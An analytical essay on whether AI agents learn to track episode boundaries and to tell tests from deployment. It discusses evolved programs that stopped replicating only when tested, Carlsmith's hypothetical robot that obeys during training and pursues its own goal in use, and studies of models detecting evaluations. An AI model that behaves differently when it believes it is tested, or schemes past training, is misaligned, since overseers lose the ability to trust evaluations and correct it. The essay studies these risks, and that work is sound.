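Duan and colleagues wanted their agents to look beyond a single episode. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an agent can learn to do this even when its designer is trying to prevent it. The agent in that paper plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so its reward depends on both its current action and its previous one.

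| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting increases the current reward by 0.5 and reduces the next step's reward by 1. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers set $\gamma = 0$, so the learner counts only the current reward, as if every step were its own episode. Such a learner should defect, and one trained with a simple policy-gradient method did.

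The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Many of the learners then cooperated. A learner that has cooperated still benefits from having done so when the program compares scores, so the program is more likely to copy that learner. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

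Plain Q-learning, with no population, also settled on 80 to 90% cooperation in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last action, so most defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most cooperative steps follow cooperation and earn 0. The learner averages these rewards without seeing the previous action, so defection can look no better than cooperation. The value it learns for an action therefore depends on its policy, as Singh and colleagues had found in other cases.

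These learners had no observations or memory, so they had no information about their place in a series of episodes. The population method linked rewards across steps by selecting among learners, and Q-learning linked them by averaging over a hidden state. An agent can therefore give up reward now for reward in a later episode without knowing its place in the series.

Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level without population-based training in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent comparisons. Swapping did not work well in a toy news recommender, where population-based training had increased both accuracy and the drift in users' interests.

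### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

A case from digital evolution shows how little an evolved program needs in order to behave differently in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Charles Ofria was studying how self-replicating programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

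Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize these and stop replicating. A mutant could therefore pass the test by not replicating there, then replicate quickly in its normal environment.

Ofria next removed the cue by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that does so half the time has an even chance of looking slow in the test. Acting at random is also the best memoryless policy in the two-step Last Moment problem. Ofria finally stopped replication rates from rising by tracking them along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

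The test determined whether the organisms' descendants survived, so they had a strong incentive, and its fixed set of inputs gave them all the information they needed. They didn't have to remember earlier tests or understand what a test is. The same collection includes a simpler case, in which organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost fitness if they stepped off it, but couldn't sense where it ended. One evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. In both cases, the organisms needed only a regularity that the researchers had left in place.

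### Goals that reach beyond the episode

The episode boundary is central to Carlsmith's question of whether ordinary training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training to gain power later. A schemer must care about something that happens after the episode. For example, if any takeover attempt would need at least six months, a model trained on shorter episodes has no incentive to join one if it cares only about reward within them.

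Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a hypothetical robot from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The robot wants to reach location B, but its trainers reward it for going to A. The robot goes through two training episodes, after which the trainers can modify it, and then three episodes of use, after which they can't. Suppose a single modification is enough to make it go to A from then on.

| Robot's plan | Visits to B |
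|---|---|
| Go to B from the start | 1 |
| Always go to A | 0 |
| Go to A in training and B in use | 3 |

A robot that cares only about the current episode goes to B immediately, whatever happens to it afterwards. A robot that cares about all five episodes does best by waiting, but it must be able to tell training from use. If training always lasts two episodes, it can do so by counting episodes. This resembles the Last Moment problem, since in both cases the agent waits until its action no longer has a downside.

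Developers may keep training a model on its conversations with users after deployment. The robot therefore needs to track whether its behaviour can still lead to a modification, not just whether it has been deployed.

Carlsmith also warns that the "intuitive episode", the natural-looking unit a designer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation, may differ from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly pushes the model to give weight to consequences. In *RL²*, the incentivized episode is the whole series. Krueger and colleagues meant it to be a single step in their experiments, but selection among learners extended it. A model may also measure time in steps or tokens, whereas the incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time. An agent may therefore be able to predict exactly when its run will stop but not how far its training incentives reach.

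There are arguments for and against goals extending past this boundary. A goal such as solving a given math problem has no natural time limit, so a model with five minutes to work on it may still have the goal of getting it solved after the time is up. But training doesn't directly reward concern for what happens later, and it penalizes such concern whenever it reduces reward now. For example, a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging people to solve the problem within a century scores badly.

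### Telling tests from use

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six open-weight models it tested. At the best layer, the probes scored above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which models scored up to 0.83 on the same measure, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests models with 1,200 multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's lifecycle a text comes from.

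Models may get these scores by recognizing familiar kinds of text. One dataset in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) contrasts school mathematics problems with real conversations, which a model could tell apart by subject alone. The study therefore had models explain their classifications and sorted the explanations by the kind of clue used. It found that larger models rely less on format and more on context, which suggests that recognizing the format does not fully explain the scores.

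Models also say, without being asked, that they may be in a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. We would expect this rise if training rewards models for attending to their own situation, but it could also come from better general reasoning or from training tasks that increasingly resembled the tests.

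Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation which reported that agents, believed to be from internal OpenAI runs in 2026, tried to find out when their runs would end. On the ladder, this counts as an agent looking for its place in an episode. It doesn't by itself show that the agents distinguished training from use.

### The deflationary reading

On the deflationary reading, remaining time is a state variable like any other. A designer could relabel "steps left" as "fuel left", for a car that burns one unit per step and stops when the tank is empty, without changing the numbers, the rewards or the best policy. The time-aware Hopper leaps on its last step, but this no more shows that it has a concept of training than driving differently on a low tank would show that the car has one.

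Reward also gives an agent no incentive to represent a fact that never changes. A robot training in simulation is always in training, so representing this fact can't help it choose a better action. The number of steps left changes constantly and affects which action is best. An agent can therefore become excellent at tracking its time limit without getting any better at distinguishing training from use.

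Being able to read elapsed time from an agent's memory is also weak evidence, since untrained recurrent networks contain this information too. Language models learn about the concept of training from text, so a model that recognizes a test may have learned to do so that way, with no contribution from time limits. The digital organisms are also consistent with this interpretation, since their trick depended on one set of inputs.

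### The continuity reading

The continuity reading starts from the fact that reinforcement learning favours using any information that helps an agent earn more reward, whether it concerns the task or the training set-up. The comparison with fuel suits a time limit that is part of the task. But when the limit exists only for training, an agent that learns when its episodes stop has learned something about the software that trains it.

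Every episode an agent experiences may be part of training, but many details of training vary. A language-model agent may have different token limits, tools and graders from one task to the next. If it can get more reward by working out from small cues how long it has, it can also get more by working out how its answer will be scored. Meta-learning agents already face pressure to identify which environment they are in, and the grader is part of that environment. A language model has already read about tests, so it only has to recognize that what it read applies to the current run.

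The connection need not be explicit. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites Cotra's argument that partial, implicit inference about context can be enough to change a model's decisions. If so, a model with no concept of testing could still defeat a test, as Ofria's organisms did. But their response to the fixed inputs could not work once those inputs changed. The practical difference between the two readings is that a model with a general idea of testing could look for other cues.

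### Observations that would favour each reading

Most existing studies examine either time within an episode or the recognition of tests, so they can't show whether one leads to the other. The following experiments would compare the two directly.

| Experiment | Favours the deflationary reading | Favours the continuity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Train matched models, with and without a reward for inferring a hidden time limit, then ask both to recognize tests | both do equally well | the model trained to infer limits does better |
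| Alter a model's internal signal for remaining time | only its timing changes | its judgement of whether it is in a test changes too |
| Remove the cue that identifies a test | the difference in behaviour disappears | the agent uses other cues it did not meet in training |
| Let an agent give up some reward for information | it pays only to learn the remaining time | it also pays to learn whether the run will be used to update it, when this doesn't affect its reward in the run |

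The first experiment is the most direct, but the models must end up with similar general ability, because a more capable model may be better at both skills. Testing them at several points in training would also help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* already follows the Olmo 3 models through successive training stages, and a researcher could add a measure of how well each version tracks its limits. If the two skills improved together only in the models rewarded for inferring limits, general improvement would be a poor explanation.

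The second experiment needs prompts that include tests without time or token limits and ordinary tasks with them. Tests state such limits more often than ordinary conversations do, so a signal for "little time left" and a signal for "this is a test" could overlap simply because limits and tests occurred together in the training text. The experiment also needs a random change of the same size as a control.
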